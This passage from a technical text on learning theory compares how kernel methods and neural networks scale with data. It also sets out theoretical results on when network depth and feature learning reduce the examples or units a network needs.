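Zhu and colleagues expected the largest gains to come from better representations and from learning algorithms that could use large datasets efficiently. Detectors built on deep networks soon provided both. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) describes one such detector and directly addresses Zhu and colleagues' question. Roughly tripling the training images, to 16,500, raised average precision on the 2007 challenge from 66.9 to 70.0 per cent. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), Agrawal, Girshick and Malik increased the labelled boxes from 13,000 to 37,000, and average precision rose from 54.1 to 59.2 per cent. Both detectors started from networks already trained to classify photographs. When Agrawal and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, the same extra boxes raised average precision from 40.7 to 52.3 per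 cent.

Tripling the data is only about half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so these results cannot rule out a plateau with more data, though researchers who later trained networks on 300 million photographs still found gains. The results do show the network improving over a range of data where part models had almost stopped improving. The network stayed the same size throughout, so it improved without any added capacity.

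The extra boxes helped more when training could adjust the whole network. Agrawal and colleagues compared this with adjusting only the last two trained layers. With 13,000 boxes, the two approaches did about equally well, at 54.1 and 53.3 per cent. With 37,000, adjusting the whole network gave 59.2 per cent and adjusting only the last two layers gave 56.0.

Another experiment, in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), kept the network's features fixed and trained only linear classifiers on top. Adding up to 500 examples per category raised average precision from 20.9 to 24.1 per cent, and adding up to 1,000 made essentially no further difference. Retraining the network on the small original set raised average precision to 26.5 per cent, and retraining it with up to 1,000 extra examples per category gave 29.7. Extra examples could still improve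 the features after they had stopped helping the classifiers.

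## Kernel methods against the networks they come from

Agrawal and colleagues' detector gained more from extra boxes when training could adjust all its layers, but the network had already been trained on a separate set of labelled photographs. Kernel methods allow a cleaner test of what adjustable features contribute. Any network has a corresponding kernel method with the same layers and starting weights but frozen features. If the network's error falls faster than the kernel's as data is added, the number of layers or parameters cannot explain the difference.

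### One weight for every example

Kernel regression predicts by comparing a new input with stored examples. Its builder first chooses a kernel K(x, x′), a formula for how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose a spam filter has stored a junk email, x₁, with the label +1 and a legitimate one, x₂, with the label −1, and their similarity is 0.5. The filter gives each stored email a weight, and its score for any email x is

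f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂)

Training chooses the weights that reproduce the two labels. The junk email gives a₁ + 0.5a₂ = 1 and the legitimate one gives 0.5a₁ + a₂ = −1, so a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −2. A new email with similarity 0.8 to the junk email and 0.4 to the legitimate one scores 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the filter treats it as junk.

With n examples there are n equations for n weights. Write H for the n-by-n table of similarities between the stored examples, y for their labels and I for the identity matrix. The solution is

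a = (H + λI)⁻¹ y

The constant λ penalises large weights, much like the first term in the formula for training a template.

Kernel regression has one weight per training example, so its capacity grows with the data. With a kernel as flexible as the Gaussian, it can approximate any reasonable rule as closely as one likes, given enough examples. Its approximation error therefore shrinks toward zero, leaving only the irreducible error as a floor.

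The error can still fall slowly. Every kernel corresponds to a possibly infinite list of features φ(x), with K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′). For example, if x consists of the counts of "invoice" and "urgent", the kernel (x · x′)² corresponds to the square of each count and √2 times their product, so a filter can use the combination of the two words without anyone listing it. But the builder fixes the features and their relative strengths before training, and the data cannot change them.

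### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network changes its features during training, but sometimes only very slightly. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that a network with suitably scaled starting weights turns into a kernel method as its layers become infinitely wide. Training has to shift the network's output by a certain amount, and in a layer with a million units each unit needs to supply only a tiny part of that shift, so the weights stay close to their random starting values.

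Near those values, calculus gives a simple approximation. Write f(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w on the input x, and w₀ for the starting weights. Then

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀, x) is a list with one entry for each weight: the rate at which the output for x changes as that weight moves. The starting weights are fixed, so the list depends only on x and works like a fixed set of features. The kernel for these features is

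K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

Under the neural tangent kernel, two photographs have a high similarity if the same small changes to the network's weights would push its output for both in the same direction.

Researchers use two versions of the kernel. They can compute it from an actual network before training, which gives what this section calls the finite kernel, with as many features as the network has weights. They can also take the limit as the network's width grows without bound, which gives the infinite kernel. Both versions keep the network's depth, since the kernel of a ten-layer network comes from calculations that run through all ten layers, but neither learns features.

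### The same network with and without feature learning

The theory guarantees that a network behaves like its kernel when its width is much larger than the number of training examples. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) point out that the width is nearly always much smaller in practice, and they measured how far real networks are from the kernel limit.

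The researchers trained a five-layer convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-5m. This is a set of artificial images that imitates CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained the network's finite and infinite kernels with the same procedure, and stopped each of the three learners where its test error was lowest. They then repeated the experiment with a similar network on photographs of house numbers, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones.

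If the error falls as m^(−b), halving it takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

| Learner | Exponent, dogs and horses | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent, house numbers | Data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite kernel | 0.185 | 42 times | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Infinite kernel | 0.213 | 26 times | 0.22 | 23 times |
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times | 0.28 | 12 times |

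Cutting the error on dogs and horses to a quarter of its value would take about 1,800 times as many pictures with the finite kernel, 670 times as many with the infinite kernel and 90 times as many with the network.

The multiples assume that error has no floor. Vyas and colleagues' formula allows for one, and the network's measured curve is a little shallower than its exponent implies. The network's error fell from 15.0 per cent with 500 pictures to 4.1 per cent with 64,000, an average slope of 0.27 on logarithmic axes.

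The network and its finite kernel have the same five layers and the same 1.5 million or so adjustable weights, far more than the number of pictures. So the gap between 0.185 and 0.307 cannot come from size, or from depth alone. It comes from the fact that training also moves the network's features. (Depth may still affect how useful those features become.)

Vyas and colleagues tested whether the gap depended on the details of training. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Tripling the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, gave 0.333, and cutting it to a tenth gave 0.262. All of these are higher than the infinite kernel's 0.213. The network's exponent fell below the kernel's, to 0.204, only when the learning rate was a thousand times smaller, so the large steps of ordinary training seem to matter a good deal. They may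 not be essential, though, because on a small artificial task the network still beat both kernels at the smallest learning rates.

When Vyas and colleagues widened a network while keeping the training set at 4,000 pictures, its test error fell at first, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. Adding parameters this way can therefore make a network learn less from the same data. The effect depends on how they scaled the starting weights, which they chose so that an infinitely wide network would become the kernel. With other scalings, even infinitely wide networks can learn features.

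### Features that keep improving

Vyas and colleagues next computed the tangent kernel at the network's final weights instead of its initial ones. When they trained a network on n pictures and fitted its final kernel to the same pictures, the kernel did about as well as the network. The change in the kernel during training is therefore enough to explain the network's advantage.

Networks kept learning better features as their training data grew, all the way up to a million pictures. Researchers trained networks on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 pictures, took the final kernel of each, and fitted every kernel to just 500 pictures. The kernels from networks trained on more data did better across the whole range.

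Kernels whose features were frozen after training on part of the data performed better at first but then improved more slowly as data was added. Those from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 pictures had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097, lower even than that of the untrained network's kernel. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar pattern in their detectors.

Other researchers had reported that the kernel changes rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then slows down. This apparent slowdown, too, came from the choice of axes. When Vyas and colleagues plotted both error and training time on logarithmic axes, they found that the kernel improved at a steady rate for most of training, after a brief start of about half a pass through the data.

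The evidence is limited to two tasks, each with two classes and small images, which Vyas and colleagues chose because kernel experiments take so much computation. They compared each network only with its own kernel, so another kernel might outperform both. They don't claim that the gap appears on every dataset.

### Five million images and a hundred terabytes

Kernels can also keep improving over a wide range of dataset sizes. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested three kernels derived from infinitely wide networks on up to five million images from CIFAR-5m. One came from a fully connected network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and the other two came from convolutional networks with eight and ten layers. Error fell slowly up to about 100 images, then followed a power law for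 all three kernels as the data grew by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

The exponent was larger for the more complex kernels, which also needed more computation, and when the test images were more like the training images. The steepness of the curve therefore depends on both the learner and the data, and a better fixed similarity measure can make the curve steeper without any feature learning.

The best of these kernels reached 91.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the highest published figure for a pure kernel method at the time. Adlam and colleagues achieved this by expanding the 50,000 training photographs twentyfold with flipped, cropped and recoloured copies. A ten-layer network of similar design had reached 96.0 per cent, so the kernel made more than twice as many errors.

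The kernels and networks were closer in other settings. With 1.6 million CIFAR-5m images, the ten-layer kernel scored 89.1 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, against 89.0 for a standard network trained on CIFAR-5m. On 100,000 somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes, the kernel scored 44.7 per cent, while two networks scored 43.1 and 45.4. Adlam and colleagues list these networks as trained without altered copies of the images. The kernels also did well on medium-sized scientific datasets about proteins and small molecules.

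The curves ended because larger training sets needed too much computation and memory, not because the error had levelled off. Kernel regression needs the similarity of every pair of examples, so doubling the data quadruples the number of similarities. Five million images make 25 trillion pairs. Only half need storing, because K(x, x′) equals K(x′, x), but at eight bytes each they still fill 100 terabytes.

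Solving the equations exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. Adlam and colleagues instead used a method that approaches the solution in steps, each of which takes time proportional to the square. Computing the similarities still took the most computation. For all of CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel takes less than a minute on one graphics processor and the ten-layer kernel takes about 300 hours, but the ten-layer kernel's error is around 10 per cent, compared with around 40 for the Gaussian.

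The computation needed to compare two images with this kernel grows with the square of the number of pixels. Networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Comparing two images of that size would take 2,401 times as much computation as comparing two at 32 by 32.

A second reason kernel methods fell behind is that their training computation grows faster with the number of examples than a network's does. For a network of fixed size, the computation in one training pass grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Even a kernel whose error fell as fast as a network's would have had to train on far fewer examples on the same machines.

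### The reply: cheaper kernels

Lu, May and colleagues (2016), in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods*, argued that researchers could get around the cost. They built on an idea by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, which replaces the table of similarities with a list of random features. For a Gaussian kernel, one draws a random direction ω and a random shift b, computes

√(2/D) · cos(ω · x + b)

and repeats this for D directions. The dot product of two such lists approximates the kernel, and the approximation improves as D grows. Logistic regression on these D features can then replace the kernel method, without any table of pairs.

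Lu and colleagues trained kernel models on 7 to 10 million examples and found that 50,000 random features often worked well. Some of their speech models combined more than 100,000 features with 1,000 classes of sound, for about 100 million weights. On four large datasets from speech and image recognition, their models came close to or surpassed well-tuned deep networks. Combining a kernel model with a network worked better than either alone, which suggests that the two had learned somewhat different things.

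The result shows that kernels can perform well at scale. It does not contradict the exponents that Vyas and colleagues measured later, because matching a network at one dataset size does not show which learning curve is steeper. Single kernels also performed worse than combinations of several, and Lu and colleagues used the training data to choose each kernel's weight, which is a limited form of feature learning.

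With D fixed, the model has a fixed number of weights, so unless its builder keeps adding features, it loses the growing capacity that made kernel regression attractive. Approximations can also reduce accuracy. Adlam and colleagues tried four other approximations of their ten-layer kernel on 1.6 million images, and all four had a higher error than the full calculation.

### A staircase of plateaus

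A theorem in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why frozen features can make learning so slow. The theorem applies to inputs made of d numbers and spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, and to any kernel whose value depends only on the angle between two inputs. This includes the tangent kernel of every fully connected network with the usual random starting weights, however many layers it has.

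Any target rule splits into parts by degree. The degree-one part is a weighted sum of the inputs, the degree-two part involves squares and products of pairs, the degree-three part involves products of three, and so on. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that if the number of examples n lies well inside the range

d^ℓ < n < d^(ℓ+1)

then kernel regression learns the target up to degree ℓ almost perfectly and learns essentially nothing of the rest. No other method that uses such a kernel can do better. The result holds in the limit of large d, and the error in each range is simply the size of the part of the target above degree ℓ. The learning curve is therefore a staircase, with a drop near d examples, another near d², another near d³, and plateaus in between.

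Suppose the spam filter's 1,000 word counts were spread in this way, which real word counts are not. Between about a thousand and a million emails, a kernel filter would learn only a weighted sum of the counts. The rule that "invoice" is a bad sign only alongside "urgent" involves a product of two counts, so the filter would begin to learn it at around a million emails. It would begin to learn a rule about three words at around a billion.

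The error stays flat partly because a kernel that treats all directions alike has to learn the contributions of all 499,500 pairs of different words in a 1,000-word vocabulary together, even if only one pair matters. At 500,000 emails, the filter's capacity would still be growing with every email and the next drop in error would be close. Someone who stopped there would see a long flat stretch and might well conclude that the filter had run out of capacity.

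A network can avoid the staircase when the target has the right form, such as a single unit. If that unit's nonlinear function is not a polynomial, part of the target lies above any degree ℓ, so a kernel of this class still has an error well above zero with d², d³ or any higher fixed power of d examples. A network with one unit, trained in the ordinary way, needs only about a constant times d log d examples, where d log d is roughly 7,000 for d = 1,000. With more examples than that, its error falls in proportion to 1/n.

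The network succeeds because training only has to find one direction, given by 1,000 weights, and can turn the unit towards it. This is feature learning with a single unit and almost no depth. A kernel has to build the same rule out of fixed features that point in every direction.

The comparison favours the network, because its builder gave it exactly the form of the target. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a small network can represent a target that depends on several directions, but they knew of no general proof that training would find it.

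### Why kernels do better on photographs

Taken literally, the staircase understates how well kernels perform. Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The theorem places the drop in error for degree two at about 784², or 615,000, examples. Yet with 60,000, kernels beat a linear rule and did about as well as a two-layer network.

In a follow-up, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explained this by dropping the assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions. Suppose the label depends on only d₀ of the d directions, and that the inputs' variance along those directions is r² times their variance along the others. The staircase then depends on an effective dimension,

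d_eff = max(d₀, d / r²)

instead of d. In one of their simulations, d was 1,024 and d₀ was 16. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, d_eff is 1,024, and a kernel needs about a million examples to learn the degree-two part. If the variance along the 16 relevant directions is 64 times larger, d_eff is 16, and about 256 examples are enough, ignoring constants.

Photographs resemble the second case. They differ mostly in coarse patterns of light and dark, and their labels depend mostly on the same patterns. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the fine detail of the clothing pictures, in both the training and test sets, so that the pictures varied more equally in all directions. The kernels' accuracy dropped quickly, while the network's dropped much less. They also replaced the coarse patterns with random ones, so that only the fine detail carried information about the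 label. The kernels again lost accuracy much faster than the networks, on both clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures.

Kernels therefore do well when the inputs vary most in the directions that matter for the label. Otherwise, a network can still learn which directions matter, although its error also rose somewhat in the simulations.

### Predicting a kernel's curve from the data

Because a kernel's features are fixed, it should be possible to predict its learning curve from the data alone. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, did this with two measurements. One was the covariance of the raw inputs, which shows how much they vary in each direction. The other was a breakdown of the target into polynomial terms. For each term, their method gives a number

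λ = c_ℓ · γ_i · γ_j · …

where the γs are the variances of the directions in the term and c_ℓ is a constant that depends on the kernel and on the term's degree ℓ. A kernel learns the terms with the largest λ first.

If c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, for example, a product of two directions with variances 0.5 and 0.4 has λ = 0.1, while a single direction with variance 0.01 has λ = 0.01. The kernel therefore learns the product well before the simpler term. The steps of the staircase would overlap on such data, which may be why the kernel curves that Adlam and colleagues measured look like smooth power laws.

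The predictions closely matched measured curves on CIFAR-5m, house numbers and ImageNet, and did not require computing a table of similarities. They were less accurate for very narrow kernels and, with some kernels, for data that vary in only a few directions. They also became less accurate as the data moved away from a bell-shaped distribution, so they worked better on photographs than on handwritten digits or tables of numbers.

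Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer networks that do learn features. These networks also learned the polynomial terms in the order of λ, so the starting kernel still set the order, but the training time for a term grew only as 1/√λ. With frozen features, ordinary training takes time in proportion to 1/λ. So if one term's λ is a hundred times smaller than another's, the frozen learner takes a hundred times as long to learn it, and the network takes about ten times as long.

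### Hard tasks and easy tasks

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) worked out when this kind of speed-up changes the scaling exponent itself. Their model starts with the features of a tangent kernel and lets training strengthen some of them relative to others. A number β measures how well the target suits the starting kernel. When β is small, much of the target lies in features that the kernel learns late.

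Every training step uses fresh examples, so the number of steps t also measures how much data the model has used. For a very large model, the error falls as

t^(−β) with frozen features

t^(−2β/(1+β)) with feature learning, if β is less than 1

If β is greater than 1, feature learning can reduce the error by a constant factor but leaves the exponent at β. Bordelon and colleagues call tasks with β below 1 hard and the others easy.

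On a hard task with β = 0.2, the exponent rises from 0.2 to 0.33, so halving the error takes 8 times as many steps instead of 32. With β = 0.5, the factor falls only from 4 to 2.8. The gain comes from feedback between the weights and the features. On a hard task, the weights have to keep growing to fit the parts of the target in weak features, and larger weights strengthen the features. The kernel therefore keeps getting stronger, and training reaches the remaining features sooner. On an easy task, the kernel stabilizes and this feedback stops.

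Feature learning also raises the exponent for computation on hard tasks and leaves it unchanged on easy ones. When a fixed amount of computation is divided optimally between model size and training steps, the exponent also depends on α, which measures how quickly the kernel's features weaken down the list. On a hard task with β = 0.2 and α = 2, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.13 to 0.18, so halving the error takes about 45 times as much computation instead of 180. Feature learning doesn't change how the error falls with model size when training time is unlimited, because in this model the number of parameters limits which features are available.

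The model is deliberately simple. It has two layers and no nonlinear units, and its error measure and training method differ from those of most modern networks. But its exponents agreed well with those of four-layer nonlinear networks learning artificial functions, and with those of networks trained on an enlarged set of about a million handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5m, the networks improved at the predicted rate at first and then faster. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that the model may be wrong to assume that every feature a real network learns is a combination of the starting ones.

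## Constructed problems where depth provably helps

A network can learn features without being deep. In the theorem by Ghorbani and colleagues, a network with a single unit avoids the plateaus that limit a whole class of kernels. What further layers add is hard to tell from real data, because nobody knows the true rule behind the labels. Theorists therefore construct problems whose rule they know, and count the units or examples that a network of each depth needs.

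### Too many templates

Bengio and LeCun (2007) made an influential early case for depth in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, when most neural networks had one hidden layer. They objected that kernel methods are shallow, with only one layer of comparisons, and that those with a Gaussian kernel are also local, because only the examples close to a new input have much influence on its score.

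A learner that relies on nearby examples needs many examples when the right answer changes often. A sum of k Gaussian bumps of equal width can cross zero at most 2k times along a straight line. In Bengio and LeCun's illustration, a line crosses a wavy boundary between two classes 19 times, so a kernel method with one such bump per stored example needs at least 10 examples to reproduce the boundary, even if the wave is regular.

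An extreme case is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Flipping any bit flips the answer, so an input's nearest neighbours always have the opposite label. For d bits, a Gaussian kernel method needs at least 2^(d−1) stored examples, half of all possible inputs. For 20 bits that is 524,288 examples, while a chain of about 20 simple logic gates can compute the same answer.

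The cost also affects the learning curve. When a kernel method of this local kind learns a smooth rule with d inputs, its squared error falls as n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of examples. With one input, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data. With 20 inputs it takes 64 times as much, and with 100 inputs about 67 million times. (If the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions, d is the dimension of that surface.)

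Only part of this argument concerns depth, though. Bengio and LeCun point out that a network with one hidden layer can compute parity with d + 1 Gaussian bumps if training can place them anywhere. They also describe a picture that contains two small motifs, each in any of D places. A kernel method needs a template for each of the D² combinations, much like the independent templates in Zhu and colleagues' detectors. A network needs only 2 × D detectors if each looks at one patch, and they all fit in one hidden layer. A fair test of depth has to compare deep networks with shallow ones that also learn their features.

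### Folding a line

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, made that comparison with a very simple function. Write r(z) = max(0, z) for a unit that replaces negative totals with zero. Two such units can compute

t(x) = 2r(x) − 4r(x − ½)

For x between 0 and 1, the graph of t is a tent that climbs from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6, so the layer in effect folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its full length.

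A second, identical layer takes the first layer's output as its input. The first layer maps both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6, so the second layer treats them alike. Its tent therefore appears twice in the graph, once on each side of the fold. A third layer makes four tents, and k layers make 2^(k−1) tents with 2^k straight pieces.

A network with one hidden layer cannot do this. Each of its units bends the graph at one point, so n units give at most n + 1 pieces. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) gives the general formula for networks with more inputs.

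| Straight pieces | Units in the deep network | Its parameters | Units in one in-between layer | Its parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 20, in 10 layers | 61 | 1,023 | 3,070 |
| 1,048,576 | 40, in 20 layers | 121 | 1,048,575 | 3,145,726 |

To turn this into a classification problem, Telgarsky took 2^k evenly spaced points and gave them alternating labels: 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A network with two units in each of 2k layers can label every point correctly. A network with l layers of at most m units gets at least a sixth of the points wrong whenever

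m ≤ 2^((k−3)/l − 1)

With k = 43 there are about 8.8 trillion points, and the deep network has 172 units. To bring its error below a sixth, a two-layer network needs more than 524,288 units per layer, a five-layer network more than 128, and a ten-layer network more than 8. At ten layers, then, the theorem rules out only very narrow networks.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to many kinds of unit and any number of inputs. For every whole number k, there is a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs by at least 1/64, averaged over all inputs, from that of any network with at most k layers and 2^k units. With k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network cannot match it even with a million units. But for k below 13, the deep network is larger than the shallow networks the theorem rules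 out, so the theorem doesn't show that depth saves units.

The theorem gives a higher minimum size for boosted decision trees, which fail with up to 2^(k³) nodes in total. With k = 3, no set of boosted trees with 134 million nodes or fewer can approximate a certain network of 93 units. A tree can apply many tests in sequence, but each one tests the original inputs, never the result of an earlier calculation. Along any straight line, a tree therefore has at most one piece per node, and boosting only adds together the numbers of pieces in the trees.

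Few practical tasks look like a zigzag with a thousand teeth, but the tents are also useful for smooth functions. Dmitry Yarotsky used the identity

x² = x − t(x)/4 − t(t(x))/16 − t(t(t(x)))/64 − …

Each added tent layer divides the largest error by four, so ten layers can square a number to within about 0.0000002. Networks can build products from squares, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and polynomials from products, so deep networks can approximate smooth functions with few units. A network with one hidden layer would need about a thousand units to square a number that precisely. But it gets within 0.0025 with ten units, and a learner with noisy labels can rarely use more precision than that.

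Telgarsky's waves vary along a single input, and his theorem compares a few layers with very many. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that one extra layer can greatly reduce the number of units needed when there are many inputs. They constructed functions that a network with two hidden layers can represent with a moderate number of units, while a network with one hidden layer needs a number that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

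### Counting labellings

The number of pieces measures how complicated a single function can be. Learning theorists usually measure a model's capacity by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of points that the model can label in every possible way. A model that separates points on a sheet of paper with one straight line has a VC dimension of 3. If three points form a triangle, a line can produce all eight ways of labeling them junk or legitimate. No set of four points allows every labeling. For example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Logistic regression on 1,000 word counts has a VC dimension of 1,001, the same as its number of parameters.

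The VC dimension limits how far a model's error on new examples can be from its error on the training examples. Once the model has seen many more examples than its VC dimension, the two errors will be close, whatever the true rule is.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out how this number depends on depth. For networks with W parameters, L layers and units like r, the largest VC dimension lies between

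c · W · L · log(W/L) and C · W · L · log W

where c and C are constants. So capacity grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers.

The proof of the lower limit shows how layers add capacity. Suppose five points have the labels 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. A network can store these labels in one weight, as the binary number 0.01101, and use later layers to read the digit for a given point. With more layers, it can read more digits from each weight. Bartlett and colleagues extracted several digits at a time, which gave them the logarithm in the lower limit.

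Their upper limit also depends on where the parameters are, because a parameter near the input counts more than one near the output. They replace L with an effective depth that accounts for this. The spam filter with one in-between layer has an effective depth of 2.0 and the equally large one with three has 3.7, so the upper limit on the deeper filter's capacity is roughly twice as high.

Doubling the capacity is a much smaller gain than doubling the number of pieces with every layer. A deep network can represent some extremely complicated functions, but only a small fraction of all the functions that complicated. Telgarsky proved that, on a set of points only moderately larger than the network's number of parameters times the square of its depth, the network gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong for most random labellings. The tent network can fit one very long pattern of labels, but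 hardly any other pattern of that length.

This restriction helps when the network can represent the true rule. In the table's second row, parameters times layers is 2,541 for the deep network and about 6.3 million for the shallow one. If training always found the best-fitting network, the deep one could learn the million-piece zigzag from far fewer examples than the shallow one.

### Why capacity proves little about learning

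In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with just one in-between layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, given enough S-shaped units. Moshe Leshno and colleagues later showed that any continuous unit works unless its function is a polynomial. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) also describes a result by Andrew Barron for functions that do not vary too rapidly. When a network with one in-between layer approximates such a function, its squared error falls in inverse proportion to its number of units, whatever the number of inputs. These functions therefore do not require depth to avoid an explosion in network size.

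Practical networks also have far more capacity than classical theory allows for. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 random labels and trained standard networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new photographs. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified most new photographs correctly.

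Both networks had the same capacity, so capacity cannot explain why only one generalised. The guarantee based on the VC dimension doesn't apply to these networks, because it requires many more examples than the model could label arbitrarily. Their success on real photographs must come from something else, such as an inductive bias that suits the data or the particular weights that training finds among all those that fit.

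### How each layer can shrink the problem for the next

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied how many examples a learner needs if its weights come from gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error. They chose targets that have layers themselves. In their main example, the input x is a list of d independent random numbers from a bell curve, and the target is

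tanh(h), with h = (a₁P(z₁) + … + a_mP(z_m)) / √m

Each z is a different weighted sum of the inputs, and there are m = √d of them. P is a fixed polynomial with a squared and a cubed term, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. With d = 10,000, the target reduces the 10,000 inputs to 100 weighted sums, reduces those to one number, and applies tanh to it. The learner receives only the 10,000 inputs and the final output.

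The table shows roughly how many examples each learner needs, ignoring constant factors. A two-layer network here has one hidden layer, and a three-layer network has two.

| Learner | To start beating a guess | With d = 10,000 | To make the next advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel method | d² | 100 million | d³, or a trillion |
| Two-layer network | d^1.5 | 1 million | d³, or a trillion |
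| Three-layer network | d^1.5 | 1 million | Nothing left to learn |

The kernel method has to learn products of pairs among all 10,000 inputs, for the same reason that its error falls in steps in Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem.

The two-layer network first learns the 100 weighted sums, which contain 100 × 10,000 unknown weights and so require about a million examples. It then effectively has 100 inputs instead of 10,000. A degree-three polynomial in 100 variables has on the order of 100³ terms, also a million, so the network can learn h with about the same number of examples.

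However, it cannot yet learn the bend. Its next step is to approximate the part of tanh that depends on h³, which contains products of three squared z's. These products have degree six, and there are on the order of 100⁶, or a trillion, terms of that degree. A wider network would not help, because the limit is the number of examples.

The three-layer network can use its second layer to compute h. It then has to learn only how the output depends on that one number, which takes very few examples. The first layer reduces the problem from 10,000 dimensions to 100, and the second reduces it from 100 to one.

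Dandi and colleagues proved the three-layer result only for a simplified form of training, in which the layers are trained one after another on fresh examples, and only when the outer curve has a linear part and the polynomial has a squared part. The two-layer figures come from the counting argument above, which they present as a heuristic.

In their simulations, the kernel method began to do better than guessing at about d²/2 examples and learned no more than the quadratic part of the target. The two-layer network began to learn at about d^1.5 examples. The three-layer network reached a lower error than their theory allows for any two-layer network at that stage. They also trained all three layers at once, as practitioners do, and argue that the network still learns by shrinking the problem.

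They expect deeper targets to behave the same way, with the number of dimensions falling at every level and the network crossing a series of thresholds as data are added. They proved only that if the earlier layers have already learned their features, the next layer can learn its own in a single training step.

### Synonyms and corrections

In 2023, Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues proposed the random hierarchy model, which is closer to photographs and sentences than random numbers and polynomials are. To generate an example, one picks a class and replaces it with a pair of high-level features, chosen from m pairs that all stand for that class. One then replaces each of those features with a pair of lower-level features, again chosen from m options, and so on for L levels. The options for a feature are synonyms, like "car park" and "parking lot".

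With three levels, seven replacements produce a string of eight symbols. If there are 10 classes and m = 10, there are 10 × 10⁷ = 100 million possible strings. The researchers found that a network with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings. For deep networks, the number needed was proportional to the number of classes times m^L, which is 10,000 here, ignoring constant factors.

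Low-level pairs become measurably correlated with the class at the smaller number. Synonyms have the same correlations, so the lower layer can learn to represent them in the same way. The next layer then receives a string half as long. As in Dandi and colleagues' example, each layer leaves a smaller problem for the one above.

In 2020 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proved a related result for networks whose depth grows with the number of input variables. Their targets are built in levels, each applying quadratic functions to the results of earlier levels. They proved that a variant of gradient descent can learn these targets with a manageable amount of data and computation, and that no kernel method can.

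In Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis, the layers have to train together. A lower layer first learns its features with some errors, because it fits part of the output that really comes from higher levels. These errors shrink when the layers above begin to account for that part, an effect Allen-Zhu and Li named backward feature correction. Dandi and colleagues' proof has no such step, because each layer finishes training before the next one starts.

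### Can training find the deep solution?

Telgarsky's theorem establishes that a compact deep network exists for certain functions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that the theorem does not prove that training will find that network. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, argued that training is most likely to fail where depth has the greatest theoretical advantage.

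Their main example is a fractal called the Cantor set. It is built by removing the middle third of the line from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Points in what remains are positive examples, and points in the gaps are negative ones. A deep, narrow network can represent this pattern by folding the pieces on top of each other, much as the tent layers do. With one in-between layer, the number of units needed grows exponentially with n.

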